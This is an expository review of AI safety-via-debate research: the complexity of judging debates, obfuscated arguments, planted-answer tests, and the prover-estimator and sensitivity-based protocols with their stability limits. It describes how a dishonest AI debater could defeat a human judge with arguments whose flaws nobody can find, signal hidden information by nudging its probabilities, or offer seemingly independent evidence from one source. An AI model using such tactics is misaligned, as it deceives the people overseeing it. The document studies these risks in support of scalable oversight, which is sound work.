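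No method can do much better. A judge who reads b bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can look at no more than 2ᵇ different places across all possible debates. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, the judge must be able to reach all n bits, so b must be at least log₂ n, or about 20 for a million-bit input. Choosing places at random lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

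Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues also prove that O(log n) bits are enough for every question that debate with an efficient judge can settle. They conclude that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, no matter how hard the question is, but that figure is the minimum. Their upper bound depends on the size of the circuit, and for a trillion gates it is still only 43 bits.

These debaters have unlimited computing power, so the result concerns only how much computation checking takes. Bob still has to find the faulty gate, and if there are a trillion gates, he may have to evaluate all of them.

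### The price is the length of the argument

A judge who accepts only arguments written out in full stops false claims from winning, but also stops true claims whose full arguments are too long to write. If an ordinary random graph has no clique of 50, an honest debater needs as many entries to show it as the liar would.

In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024) consider an AI system that has learned an efficient rule of thumb from its training data. The system may need only a few steps to reach an answer, while an argument that a person could judge might be as long as the whole training set. If human judgement and the system's thinking are both computations, a widely held thesis implies that either can simulate the other with at most a polynomial slowdown, which is a theoretical reason to think such an argument exists. But Brown-Cohen and Irving point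 out that the polynomial might be n¹⁰⁰.

Their protocol can also handle tasks that require finding a solution or plan first. Alice proposes a plan and writes out an argument that it will work, and Bob looks for a wrong step. The time bounds apply once both debaters have the plan, so they don't include the work of finding it. This covers the problems in MA, with Arthur also able to use human judgement. The protocol therefore reaches but doesn't exceed the limit that Barnes and Christiano set for efficient debaters.

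### Proofs that a liar cannot find

Some cryptographic methods make the false claim itself hard to produce, so the judge needs no refuter. The most familiar is the digital signature. A bank uses a secret key to attach a short string to a message, and anyone with the bank's public key can check in a fraction of a millisecond that the string fits the message. To claim falsely that the bank signed another message, the builder would have to forge a string that fits it. In a well-designed scheme, no known method of forging is feasible, and the judge can reject any message without a valid signature.

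A signature shows who signed a message, but not whether the message is true. In a debate, it could stop a liar from inventing a quotation or a measurement if the source had signed the real one.

Computationally sound proofs go further by showing that a program produced a stated result. Unlike in ordinary mathematics, false statements may have proofs that pass the check, but no efficient algorithm can find them. Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali worked out the standard construction in the 1990s. The prover runs the program and writes a record of the run in a highly redundant form, in which a false result causes errors in many places. The PCP theorem guarantees that such a form exists for any proof that is quick to check. The prover then compresses the record into a short hash and uses the hash to choose, in effect at random, which places in the record to reveal. The judge checks those places and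 confirms that they come from the hashed record.

Suppose a false record has a one in two chance of surviving each check, and the prover must reveal enough places for 128 checks. A false record then passes all of them with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. False proofs exist, because there are so many possible records that some false ones will pass by luck. But a liar would need around 2¹²⁸ attempts to find one, while an honest prover needs only one attempt.

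In *How to Delegate Computations Publicly*, Kalai, Paneth and Yang (2019) constructed single-message proofs that anyone can check, covering all polynomial-time computations. The scheme needs a public string generated in advance. Its security depends on an assumption about certain algebraic groups, and an attacker who broke the assumption could show it by passing an efficient test. Earlier schemes of this kind relied on idealized hash functions or on assumptions that are less standard or harder to test.

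For claims about the output of a feasible program, then, lying can take vastly more computation than telling the truth. But few claims in a debate are of this kind. The redundant encoding has to break the program's own code into pieces, and nobody has code for a person's judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the main theorems about checking a single powerful prover, including the PCP theorem, are false for computations that query a black box. They therefore need a second debater, who can point to the step that a person should look at.

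### Questions with a planted answer

If the full argument is too long, the debaters might unpack only the parts in dispute. Suppose Alice's argument has a million large steps that an AI system can follow but a person can't, and each consists of a million small steps that a person could judge, making a trillion small steps in total. Alice writes only the large steps, and Bob picks one. Alice unpacks it into its small steps, Bob picks one of those, and a person judges it. Alice has written two million steps in all.

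This works if Bob knows which large step is wrong. But Alice can fill her argument with large steps whose truth neither debater knows, as in the RSA-2048 example. To find the false one, Bob may have to unpack them all. That would take him a trillion steps to her two million, a ratio of 500,000 that grows in proportion to the length of the argument.

Alice is bluffing here, since she claims she can answer questions that she can't. Brown-Cohen and Irving propose that Bob test her with a question whose answer he has planted. Suppose Alice has divided the possible factors of a large number into ranges and claims that none of them contains a prime factor. Bob multiplies two random primes of suitable size and shows the product to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. He asks whether there is a prime factor in a range that he knows contains one. With small numbers, he might multiply 101 by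 113 and ask whether 11,413 has a prime factor between 100 and 110. If the copy says no, Bob names 101, and the judge can confirm with one division that the copy was wrong.

Here the refuter, Bob, plants the problem with a single multiplication, and Alice would have to factor the product to be sure of her answer.

If the copy commits to an answer, Bob may make the planted question the subject of the rest of the debate, and he will win if the answer is wrong. If the copy says that it doesn't know, he has to go back to the original argument and challenge one of its steps. For this to work in general, two conditions must hold:

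- Bob can produce questions of the relevant kind together with a witness that lets him answer them, although neither debater could answer them otherwise.
- Alice can't distinguish these questions from the ones that really come up in the debate.

Factoring meets both conditions, because whoever made RSA-2048 also multiplied two random primes. Bob has to choose his primes the same way. If his were unusually close together, for example, the copy might notice and admit that it didn't know, while Alice kept bluffing about RSA-2048. With planted cliques, Bob would have to plant quietly, because otherwise Alice could gain a slight advantage by counting edges.

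The method also depends on one-way functions. In Pessiland, which has none, Alice could still bluff about hard problems, but she could solve any problem whose answer Bob had planted, so she would pass every test without learning anything about the questions in the debate.

Brown-Cohen and Irving give a counterexample showing that one-way functions aren't always enough either. It uses a cryptographic hash function h that turns two n-bit strings, x and w, into one n-bit string. Given a random x, the problem is to find a w for which h(x, w) is all zeros. Bitcoin miners solve an easier version, in which only some of the output has to be zeros. If h behaves like a random function, about 63% of the strings x have a solution. Alice can claim that a particular x has no solution, and nobody will be able to correct her. But Bob can't plant a solution, because finding even one pair x and w that gives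 all zeros is as hard for him as for anyone else.

A small change to the problem makes planting easy. The problem now gives two random strings, x and y, and asks for a w such that h(x, w) = y. Bob picks x and w at random, computes y = h(x, w), and shows Alice x and y. Without w, she can't tell that y isn't random. Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest that the difference is whether Bob can adjust the target to fit his solution. One can likewise plant a clique by adding edges to the graph, or a solution to a logic formula by choosing which variables to negate.

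In a real debate, the questions come from the subject, so Bob may not be free to choose them. Any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can be written as "find w such that the check on x and w gives y", and Bob can always pick x and w and compute y. But it isn't clear how he should choose them so that the resulting problem resembles the questions that arise in the debate.

Brown-Cohen and Irving considered removing this difficulty by assuming that whenever a problem comes up in debates, the problem with the reversed check comes up nearly as often. Bob could then pick any x and w. If w passes the check, he has a solved instance of the original problem, and if it fails, he has a solved instance of the reversed one. But reversing the check can turn an easy problem into a hard one. For example, an efficient algorithm can decide whether a network has a path between two points, without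 repeated stops, of length at most k. The reversed problem asks for a path longer than k, and finding long paths is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. The assumption would therefore require debaters who can find short paths to find long ones too, which nobody should expect of an efficient debater.

### "I don't know"

A reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* raised the simpler objection that the fresh copy of Alice could answer "I don't know" to every planted question. The rules then send Bob back to the original argument, where he is as stuck as before.

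To hold this answer against Alice, the judge would need a reason to believe that Bob's problems and the one in the debate are about equally hard. This is plausible for products of random primes, so if Alice admits she can't factor any of Bob's numbers, she probably can't factor the number in the debate either. But if the two questions are about mechanics and Bob made one of them up, Alice might honestly be able to answer only the real one. In its reply to the reader, the team conceded that it didn't know how to state such a similarity assumption in a useful form, or how to make this protocol work without one.

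The same discussion produced a more hopeful suggestion, that severe cases may be rare. Many tasks ask for the best example of something, and more work usually leads to a slightly better one. If Alice falsely claims to have found the best, Bob can often win by searching a little longer than she did. A judge could also hold the debate twice, giving each side the larger budget in turn, and see whether the outcome changed. Factoring is unusual because the gap between having nothing and having a factor is very wide. The hope is that problems with such gaps also have extra structure that a protocol could use, though nobody in the discussion showed that they do.

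### Reading the opponent's reasoning

A builder that has planted a flaw knows exactly where it is, so it isn't bluffing. The honest side may be able to learn the flaw's location from it. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presents one of the later protocols in which Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. A reader called Gurkenglas asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving replied that Alice shouldn't be able to hide anything from Bob if the two are similar systems and he can see her thoughts or the material she is working from.

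This would make a planted clique useless to Alice. She has to choose the vertices before she can link them, so the list appears in her working, and Bob can copy it out for the judge. He can do the same with the seed of a generator or the input to a one-way function.

Irving offered this as a design principle for debates, not a theorem. The formal model assumes it by letting both debaters call the same set of functions. He added that the principle fails if Alice is stronger than Bob or very different from him, because she could then steer the argument in ways he couldn't follow even if he could see her reasoning.

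Bob also needs a record of how Alice made the claim, not only of what she thinks during the debate, because a builder can delete a generator's seed after using it. If the hard problem came from a user or another outside source, there may be no such record for him to read.

Access also doesn't help with a flaw that Alice herself can't locate. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The code is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't locate them, and the programmer probably can't either. The programmer's notes might reveal haste or carelessness, but not which lines are faulty. Barnes was playing both sides, so she had complete access to the dishonest side's reasoning about the water pipes, but it didn't help her.

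## First dispute: whether a claim that cannot be refuted must be believed

An obfuscated argument deceives a judge only if the judge believes every argument in which nobody can point to a false step. The judge could follow a stricter rule and reject any long argument that a single hidden error would overturn. This rule would prevent a liar from winning with such an argument, but it would also defeat an honest debater whose true conclusion depends on one.

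Complexity theorists call a debate method sound if false claims don't win, and complete if true claims can win. Suppose a judge sees 100 long arguments, 50 correct and 50 with a flaw that nobody can locate. If the judge can't tell them apart, believing them all means accepting 50 falsehoods, and rejecting them all means losing 50 truths. Starting with 95 correct arguments doesn't help much, because training will produce more flawed ones once they start to win.

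Researchers now have methods that stop liars from winning with arguments whose flaws nobody can find. They disagree about how much this achieves, because the methods also reject some true claims.

### Doubt without a located flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) lets the refuter express doubt without saying where the error is. Alice, the prover, says whether a claim is true, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that it is. Alice then breaks the claim into subclaims, and Bob says how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is. Alice picks the subclaim whose probability she thinks Bob got most wrong, and they repeat the process on it until they reach a subclaim that a person can judge. In the earlier protocols, Bob had to choose which subclaim to challenge.

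Alice scores points by showing that Bob is wrong. In each round she says whether his probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. A trusted random number generator then draws answers to her subclaims using Bob's probabilities for them, and the judge's computer works out whether those answers make the current claim true. If Alice said "too low", she gains 1 minus Bob's probability for the claim if it comes out true, and loses Bob's probability if it comes out false. The signs are reversed if she said "too high", and she scores nothing if she said "about right". So on average she gains only if Bob's probabilities for the subclaims are inconsistent with his probability for the claim and she has correctly predicted the direction.

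In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the random draw. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first probability agrees with her answer. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with 100 steps, all of which must be true for the conclusion to hold. Exactly one step is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob knows from other evidence that the conclusion is false, so he gives it a probability of zero. He says that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so he gives each step a 99% probability of being true.

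These probabilities let Bob defeat the argument without finding the flaw. Every draw from them contains one false step, so the conclusion always comes out false, as he said it would. Alice can pick a step and say that 99% is too low. She will be right 99 times out of 100 and gain 0.01 each time, but she will lose 0.99 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. She also gets no reward at the start, because Bob gave her answer no chance of being right.

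The same approach works for the claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factors. Bob runs a primality test and gives the claim a probability of zero. If Alice then divides the possible values of the smaller factor into two ranges, Bob can say that exactly one of them contains it. He can give each range the probability that the debaters' knowledge supports, and Alice can't improve on those probabilities unless she can factor the number.

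If Alice knew which of the 100 steps was false, she could pick that step, say that Bob's 99% was too high, and gain 0.99 by exposing her own error. Bob therefore needs access to whatever Alice knows, so that he can give probabilities she can't improve on. He doesn't need to know whether each subclaim is true.

### What Bob's probabilities cost him

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find such probabilities, however hard the subclaims are. They fix Alice's strategy and start Bob with arbitrary probabilities. Then they look for a test that uses Alice's knowledge to distinguish Bob's probabilities from the truth, on average over the questions that come up. For example, Bob might give 50% to each subclaim in a group that Alice can recognize, when 70% of them are true. When they find such a test, they use it to correct Bob's probabilities and then look for another.

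If Alice offers q subclaims at a time, the corrections stop after about 2^q/δ² of them, because no test of this kind then has an advantage of δ or more. Bob's strategy is then a small circuit that applies all the corrections and calls Alice's strategy when needed. Its size is at most a constant times q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question, d is the number of levels of subclaims, and η is the most that Alice can gain on average by exploiting Bob's mistakes.

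The size of the circuit doesn't depend on how long it would take to settle the subclaims. Bob's disadvantage therefore has a limit, even when he would have to find a planted clique or factor a large number to locate the flaw.

The limit can still be large. The factor 2^(3q) is 64 if Alice offers two subclaims at a time, but about a billion if she offers ten. The proof also gives no practical way to find Bob's strategy, because each correction requires knowing the true answers. The Alignment Project, an international fund for AI safety research, lists as an open problem whether the proof's exponential-time procedure is necessary, and expects that it is. In practice, training would have to find a good Bob by trial and error.

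Bob's strategy is also tailored to one Alice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend training Bob for several steps after every change to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her.

### Why an honest argument can lose

Bob can use the same probabilities against a true conclusion. Suppose Alice's 100 steps are all true, but Bob says that the conclusion is false and that exactly one step is wrong, with every step equally likely to be the wrong one. His probabilities are consistent with each other, and he is off by only one percentage point on each step. A person who judges one of the steps will confirm that it is true, but Alice gains only 0.01 from this.

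Whether this lie benefits Bob depends on how the protocol weights the rounds. The designer chooses a number ρ, and each round counts ρ times as much as the one before. With one level of subclaims, the person's verdict has a weight of 1, the consistency check 1/ρ, and Alice's opening answer 1/ρ². If ρ is 4 and Bob is honest, Alice gets 1/16, or 0.0625, for her true answer. If he lies about the 100 steps, she gets only 0.01.

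The lie doesn't work against a conclusion with more support. Suppose 66 of 99 published papers favour a certain drug, and Alice claims that most of them do. To make her claim false, Bob has to say that at least 17 of the 66 papers don't support the drug. However he spreads his doubt, he has to give at least one paper a 26% chance of not supporting it. Alice picks that paper, a person confirms that it supports the drug, and she gains at least 0.26. This is more than the 0.0625 Bob would have lost by telling the truth, so he does better to be honest.

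Brown-Cohen and colleagues use stability to describe the difference. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε, the conclusion comes out wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. With 100 steps that must all be true, errors of 1% can make the conclusion wrong every time, so ρ has to be 100. For the 66 papers, ρ is about 4.

An earlier version of the paper, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others. The corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. The two probabilities can differ greatly. When Bob says that exactly one of 100 steps is false, each step on its own is 99% likely to be true, but if the first 99 are true, the last one is certainly false. Three authors who joined the paper for the new version found and fixed the error.

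The designer could accept the argument with 100 steps by setting ρ to 100. Alice's opening answer would then have a weight of 1/10,000, and Bob would lose more by lying than he saved. But the reward for a true answer shrinks quickly as ρ and the number of levels grow. With d levels, it is 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/4,096 for ρ = 4 and five levels. For honesty to be the better strategy, Alice must gain less than this from Bob's mistakes. The size of Bob's circuit grows with the inverse square of the allowance η, so this requirement alone makes the circuit about 17 million times larger.

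If Alice knows the answers to all her subclaims and her argument is stable enough, the theorem guarantees that she can earn this reward no matter what Bob does. Even without these conditions, she can't win with a lie. A developer can also use Alice's average score to tell whether training has worked, since the score falls below the guaranteed level if she often gives wrong answers or can't find stable arguments for the right ones.

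Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to reject unstable arguments, because a conclusion that depends delicately on many imprecise human judgements is suspect. This is a good reason to distrust a chain of 100 opinions. It is a weaker reason to distrust a mathematical proof or a computer program, where a single error can ruin the whole but every step may be certain.

### Random checks and sensitivity

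*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Alice again breaks her claim into subclaims, but she now says which are true. Bob checks how many false subclaims it would take to overturn her conclusion. If too few would be enough, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, without needing any idea which ones are false, and the debate continues with that one.

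Suppose Alice claims that two thirds of the papers on a subject support her conclusion, and the judge will accept it if more than half do. If the conclusion is false, she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. That is at least a quarter of the papers she cites, since 1/6 divided by 2/3 is 1/4. Checking one of her cited papers at random therefore catches the lie with a probability of at least 1/4.

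But if Alice claims that 50 out of 99 papers support her, a single false one is enough to change the result. A random check might then have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure.

Li and colleagues measure fragility by fractional block sensitivity, the same quantity as ρ in the definition of stability. A set of subclaims is sensitive if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that all the subclaims can have when each has a weight of zero or more and the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1.

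This number determines how often a random check succeeds. Bob uses the weights that give the smallest total, ρ, and picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting the subclaims she has wrong would reverse it, so those subclaims form a sensitive set. Their weights therefore add up to at least 1, and Bob picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ.

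For the 66 papers out of 99, every sensitive set includes at least 17 of the papers that Alice counts as support. Bob can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. The larger her majority, the fewer checks Bob needs:

| Papers said to support the claim, out of 99 | False ones needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 |
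| 50 | 1 | 50 |

If a conclusion holds only when all q steps are true, each step is a sensitive set by itself. Each step must therefore have a weight of 1, so ρ equals q, which makes long chains of reasoning the worst case.

The opposite extreme is a conclusion that needs only one of several separate arguments to succeed. If the conclusion is false, all of the arguments must fail. If Alice claims that they all succeed, Bob will find an error whichever one he picks, so ρ is 1.

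When the subclaims have subclaims of their own, Bob has to pick a false one at every level. Over d levels, his chance of reaching a false claim that a person can judge is at least 1/ρ^d. Repeating the debate about ρ^d log n times, where n is the length of the original question, will almost certainly catch a lie.

For example, suppose each claim depends on 99 subclaims, ρ is 4, and there are five levels. The full argument has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom level. One debate has at least a 1/1,024 chance of catching a lie, so about 7,100 debates have a 99.9% chance of catching it. A person judges one claim in each debate.

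Barnes and Christiano's tree with a single false leaf allows no such saving. Each claim depends on two subclaims that must both be true, so ρ is 2. Over 20 levels, ρ^d is 1,048,576, the same as the number of leaves.

Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for every question, while the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. In Li and colleagues' protocol, each debater also does best by being honest whatever the other does, so Bob's strategy doesn't have to be tailored to Alice's. The researchers expect this to make training easier and more stable. But both protocols treat fragile arguments the same way. If the limit on ρ is 4, Alice loses immediately when she truthfully reports that 50 of 99 papers support her.

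### A limit on better protocols

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can accept more fragile arguments with the same number of human judgements, assuming that every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ. Any reliable method of checking such an argument must use on the order of ρ^d judgements, where d is the number of levels in the tree of subclaims, even if Bob is honest and can see the whole tree. For ρ = 4 and five levels, being right 90% of the time takes at least 820 judgements.

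The proof supposes that the judge and Bob can ask m questions between them. They can't ask about everything, so there must be some set of claims at the bottom of the tree that they examine with probability at most m/ρ^d, even though changing people's answers to exactly those claims would reverse the correct conclusion. The judge would almost never notice such a change.

The assumption is that human judgement is a black box, meaning that the only way to find out what a person would say about a claim is to ask, and the answer gives no information about what they would say about other claims. The total also includes the questions Bob uses to work out the answers for himself. This is why the result doesn't conflict with doubly-efficient debate, where a person answers only one question but Bob may have to work through the whole argument.

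The proof allows people's answers to change on a few claims and stay the same on all the others. General knowledge often rules that out, because it connects real judgements about different claims. Someone who accepts that energy is conserved, for example, can reject a thousand designs for perpetual motion machines without examining their parts. If Bob knows where an error is likely to be, he may be able to find it with far fewer than ρ^d questions.

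Some proof systems use a program's own code, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that these could be adapted to human judgement. They leave open whether some weaker assumption about how people's judgements are related would allow a better protocol.

### Barnes's reply

The technical work in the 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate impressed Barnes, but in a public discussion she wrote that the paper shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also found the title a bit misleading and expected the authors to change it. The 2026 version has the same title, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues write in the abstract that they "mitigate" the problem.

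Another participant asked why she thought this. She might have already known that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness, in which case the paper would still be new to most people, or she might have doubted that proving that Bob's strategy exists had any practical value.

Barnes replied that she had always seen obfuscated arguments as a completeness problem. In their original report, she and Christiano had asked how to distinguish certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones. They had never claimed that a judge couldn't get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She also thought the new protocol didn't solve the examples in that report.

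The record supports her account of the original question, since her report with Christiano had already made an exception for arguments that could survive a few errors. But the newer results go beyond a rule to ignore suspicious arguments, because the theorems give the judge a way to measure which ones to reject and show what accepting more would require. A judge who rejected every long and complicated argument would also have to reject the claim about 66 of 99 papers, which both protocols can accept.

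Barnes saw two ways the problem might still be manageable. Obfuscated arguments might rarely come up in practice, or someone might find a protocol that recognizes when the honest debater has a quick way of finding errors. In the RSA-2048 debate, for instance, the debaters can quickly judge a lemma about primality tests, but not which range contains a factor. Both arguments can be long and fragile when the debaters write them out for a person, so stability doesn't distinguish them. A protocol that could detect which argument the debaters can judge quickly could accept the honest one.

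Such a protocol would have to get around Li and colleagues' lower bound. The bound applies when Bob can learn about the leaves only by asking, whereas Barnes is interested in debaters who can use their concepts to decide which branch to examine.

Participants also disagreed about how many arguments the stability condition excludes. One read the 2025 definition as ruling out any argument in which errors can build up, such as a proof that needs all its steps. Another answered that stability can be traded against the size of the argument, and that what matters is how quickly the judge gains evidence about who is lying. The later bounds express this trade-off as ρ^d. An argument with ten essential steps and one level needs about ten checks, which is feasible, but one with six such levels needs about a million.

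Participants also came up with a simple factual question that is unstable, namely whether the largest person alive is a man. Suppose someone argues for an answer by estimating how often a random man is larger than a random woman. If the estimate is close to 50%, a tiny change in it can reverse the conclusion.

### Independent evidence

A fragile argument can become stable if each of its steps has enough separate support. In 1956, John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by using many copies of each part and taking a majority vote. Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the same idea to human judgements. To support a judgement, Alice offers several other questions that bear on it independently, and the judge goes by the majority of the answers.

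If each answer is wrong a third of the time, the majority of 101 independent answers is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But if all 101 people rely on the same textbook, and the textbook has a one in three chance of being wrong, the majority is still wrong a third of the time. The extra 100 answers have made the judge more confident without making the conclusion more reliable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an argument is stable if every judgement has enough independent evidence, but the amount each judgement needs grows exponentially with the number of levels. Their theorem also uses a stability value of ρ = 1/2, which fits only the older definition. Under the corrected definition, ρ is at least 1 whenever the conclusion depends on the subclaims, so the theorem would have to be restated.

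They caution that nobody can verify independence just by asking for more judgements. In the textbook example, the 101 answers would look the same whether people had worked them out separately or copied them, so the judge has to know something about where the evidence came from. The Alignment Project warns that an AI system could make people overconfident by offering many pieces of evidence that seem independent but come from the same source. It lists detecting this as an open problem, and notes that human biases are strongly correlated between people and over time.

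Alice must also be able to answer the extra questions. Otherwise, someone could easily make any argument look stable by rewriting it in a redundant mathematical form, like the one used in computationally sound proofs, where a single error spreads to many places. Nobody, including Alice, would know what a person's judgement implied about most of the questions in such a form.

Even an argument with plenty of evidence usually has a fragile point. The Alignment Project gives the example of a debater who restates a vague question more precisely and then offers a lot of evidence about the new version. If the restatement is wrong, all the evidence is about the wrong question. The theorems treat such steps as known to both debaters, which the Alignment Project considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. It hopes that avoiding deliberate mistakes will require less stability than avoiding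 accidental ones, but nobody has proved this.

The judge at the bottom of the tree has to be reliable too. In the example with five levels and ρ = 4, a lie may show up in only about 7 out of 7,100 debates. A person who wrongly rejects 1% of true claims would find fault with an honest Alice in about 71 of them. This difficulty does not arise in the theorems because human judgement is their standard of truth.

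Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about training in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. In their model, the debaters have to learn from the verdicts what will convince the judge. The paper constructs problems in which debaters with a perfect judge learn the right answers after only D mistakes, but k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to D × k. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes, plus a smaller term. Debaters may therefore learn poorly even from a judge who is usually right.

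Debaters also have some freedom in how they reach a correct verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines this freedom in doubly-efficient debate, where Alice states a probability at each step and the judge tolerates small errors. The tolerance is about 1/600 for the most stable arguments the paper considers. Alice can push each probability slightly up or down to signal something unrelated to the question, and still win. Each signal carries little information, but the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper suggests checking for errors that persist over many rounds, which limits the signalling but makes more work for the judge. This result doesn't make the winning claim less believable, but it is a reason not to trust everything else the judge may pick up from the debate to the same degree.

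### What would settle the dispute

The theorems don't establish how many important true claims have stable arguments. Researchers could collect claims that experts know to be true, ask skilled debaters for their best arguments, and calculate ρ at each level. If ρ^d is usually in the thousands or less, it may be reasonable to reject the remaining arguments to keep liars from winning. If most useful claims in science or engineering need millions of checks, Barnes's objection is decisive in practice, and debate needs a way to recognize honest arguments that are fragile.

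One participant in the discussion with Barnes suggested testing this on questions about mathematical proofs, such as whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters can see the textbook, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater can present a different, correct proof, so the honest debater has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use. It isn't clear what independent evidence for that would look like, so the question is a good test of whether stable arguments exist outside convenient examples. Barnes wanted experiments to use well-trained judges who study each debate closely, and to measure whether they answer correctly with very high reliability, not only whether they do significantly better than some baseline.

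Researchers could test judgements of independence similarly, by giving judges evidence whose origins the experimenters know and asking which pieces share a source. The Alignment Project also asks whether debate itself could settle such questions. But a debate about whether two pieces of evidence are independent would need its own stable argument, and if that argument relied on a majority of further evidence, the judge would have to know whether that evidence was independent too.

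## Second dispute: whether ordinary language can hide a flaw as a random graph can

Judges have trouble telling whether two pieces of evidence are independent because facts about the world are usually connected. In a random graph, a separate coin toss decides whether each pair of vertices is joined by an edge, so looking at one part of the graph reveals almost nothing about the rest. The case for cheap falsehoods relies on this independence and on several other properties of mathematical problems, and an argument in words may lack some or all of them.

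### Spotting the hard step

In the debate about RSA-2048, the judge can see that settling the liar's claims would amount to factoring, and Barnes and Christiano thought people should be able to disallow such arguments. The honest debater could help by showing that anyone who could reliably answer such questions could use the answers to factor large numbers.

This works in mathematics because mathematicians have a long list of problems that resist every known method. Nobody has such a list for physics, let alone for politics or medicine. The claim that water pressure is higher in one pipe than in another looks like any other line in a textbook. Barnes and Christiano couldn't distinguish their obfuscated arguments from honest ones. They told a reader that an expert might well find such an argument suspicious, but that the suspicion doesn't help unless the expert can explain it to the judge.

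The reader proposed holding a second debate about whether the liar's argument was obfuscated. The team agreed that this was the obvious next step, but noted that an expert's suspicion may rest only on a feeling, gained from solving many physics problems, that one approach is messy and another clean. A judge who has solved none can't check that feeling, and a liar can claim to have it too.

The team didn't test whether judges could sort honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and trained judges might do better than it expected.

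The structure of an obfuscated argument might also reveal that it is obfuscated. A reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* pointed out that the builder has to spread the chance of error over many steps, because the refuter would challenge any step that was much more doubtful than the others. Spreading the doubt is easy with ranges of possible factors, but it may often be hard in other subjects, and people may be able to tell when it is hard. The reader suggested trying to write an obfuscated argument about primality testing and, if that proved difficult, looking for the reason. Until someone finds a rule for telling when doubt is hard to spread, judges can recognize the hard step mainly in debates that touch on a famous hard problem.

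### Lies that contradict known facts

The same reader suspected that it might be hard to construct "a lie that isn't going to contradict itself pretty quickly", even in some of the worst cases for debate. One such case is an AI system that has learned to translate a language from texts in that language alone. It can't justify its translation of a word by pointing to a dictionary. But if it deliberately translates the word for "left" as "north", the judge will soon read about a man who writes with his north hand. To keep the lie going, the system has to mistranslate other words to match, and those words appear in many other sentences.

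This lie resembles a planted clique so large that its members stand out, because it leaves many traces and a refuter can notice each one separately. By contrast, when the clique has only 50 of 10,000 vertices, a refuter who finds an edge between two members learns almost nothing, because half of all pairs have an edge.

Suppose a false claim conflicts with a fraction p of the facts that a refuter might check it against. Then r random checks find a conflict with probability 1 − (1 − p)ʳ. If p is 1/50, 150 checks give a 95% chance of finding one. If a builder says a bridge opened in 1950 when it opened in 1970, p is probably much higher, because maps, photographs and newspapers from the years between all conflict with the claim. If p is one in a million, the refuter needs about three million checks for the same 95% chance.

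Connections between facts also weaken the 50% recipe, in which the builder rests each step on a new proposition that neither debater can settle. With 20 independent propositions, a refuter who guesses has about one chance in a million of reaching the false leaf. If all 20 follow from three underlying facts, and the refuter knows how, it has to guess only those three and has a one in eight chance. Barnes has since called it plausible that the recipe fails for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured.

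Some lies do have few consequences. A builder can lie about a private conversation, a measurement that nobody repeated, or the motives of someone who has died. Small errors are also safe. If a tax raised 3.9 billion and a report says 4.1 billion, the report conflicts with very little else. Predictions are more troublesome, because their consequences may be enormous but haven't happened yet. During a drug's first year on the market, no patient's record can contradict the claim that it causes no cancers after twenty years.

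Finding a contradiction doesn't always end the argument, either. Another reader of Barnes and Christiano objected that people argue most when whole worldviews clash, and that wrong beliefs come in sets, in which some beliefs excuse the contradictions that others cause. A refuter who points out a contradiction then has another claim to refute. The builder's work gets harder too, since every new excuse has to fit everything said so far. The tactic takes the least work when the builder can borrow excuses from an ideology whose followers have spent generations making it consistent.

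### A hard step that matters

A hard problem is useful to the builder only if the conclusion depends on it. Nobody can get a drug approved by arguing that it is safe if the smaller factor of RSA-2048 ends in 3, because the judge will reject the connection between the factor and the drug's safety.

The claim that a drug has no dangerous exceptions comes close to hiding a flaw as well as a random graph can. Suppose a health service has records of 400,000 patients who took a new drug, with 500 yes-or-no facts about each patient, such as diagnoses, other medicines and test results. Each fact is true of 5% of patients, independently of the others, and the usual risk of serious bleeding is 2%. The builder claims that no combination of three facts makes the drug dangerous. But one combination raises the risk to 40%. About 50 patients have it, and 20 of them bled. Anyone told the three facts can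 check this in moments, but the refuter has 20,708,500 combinations to search.

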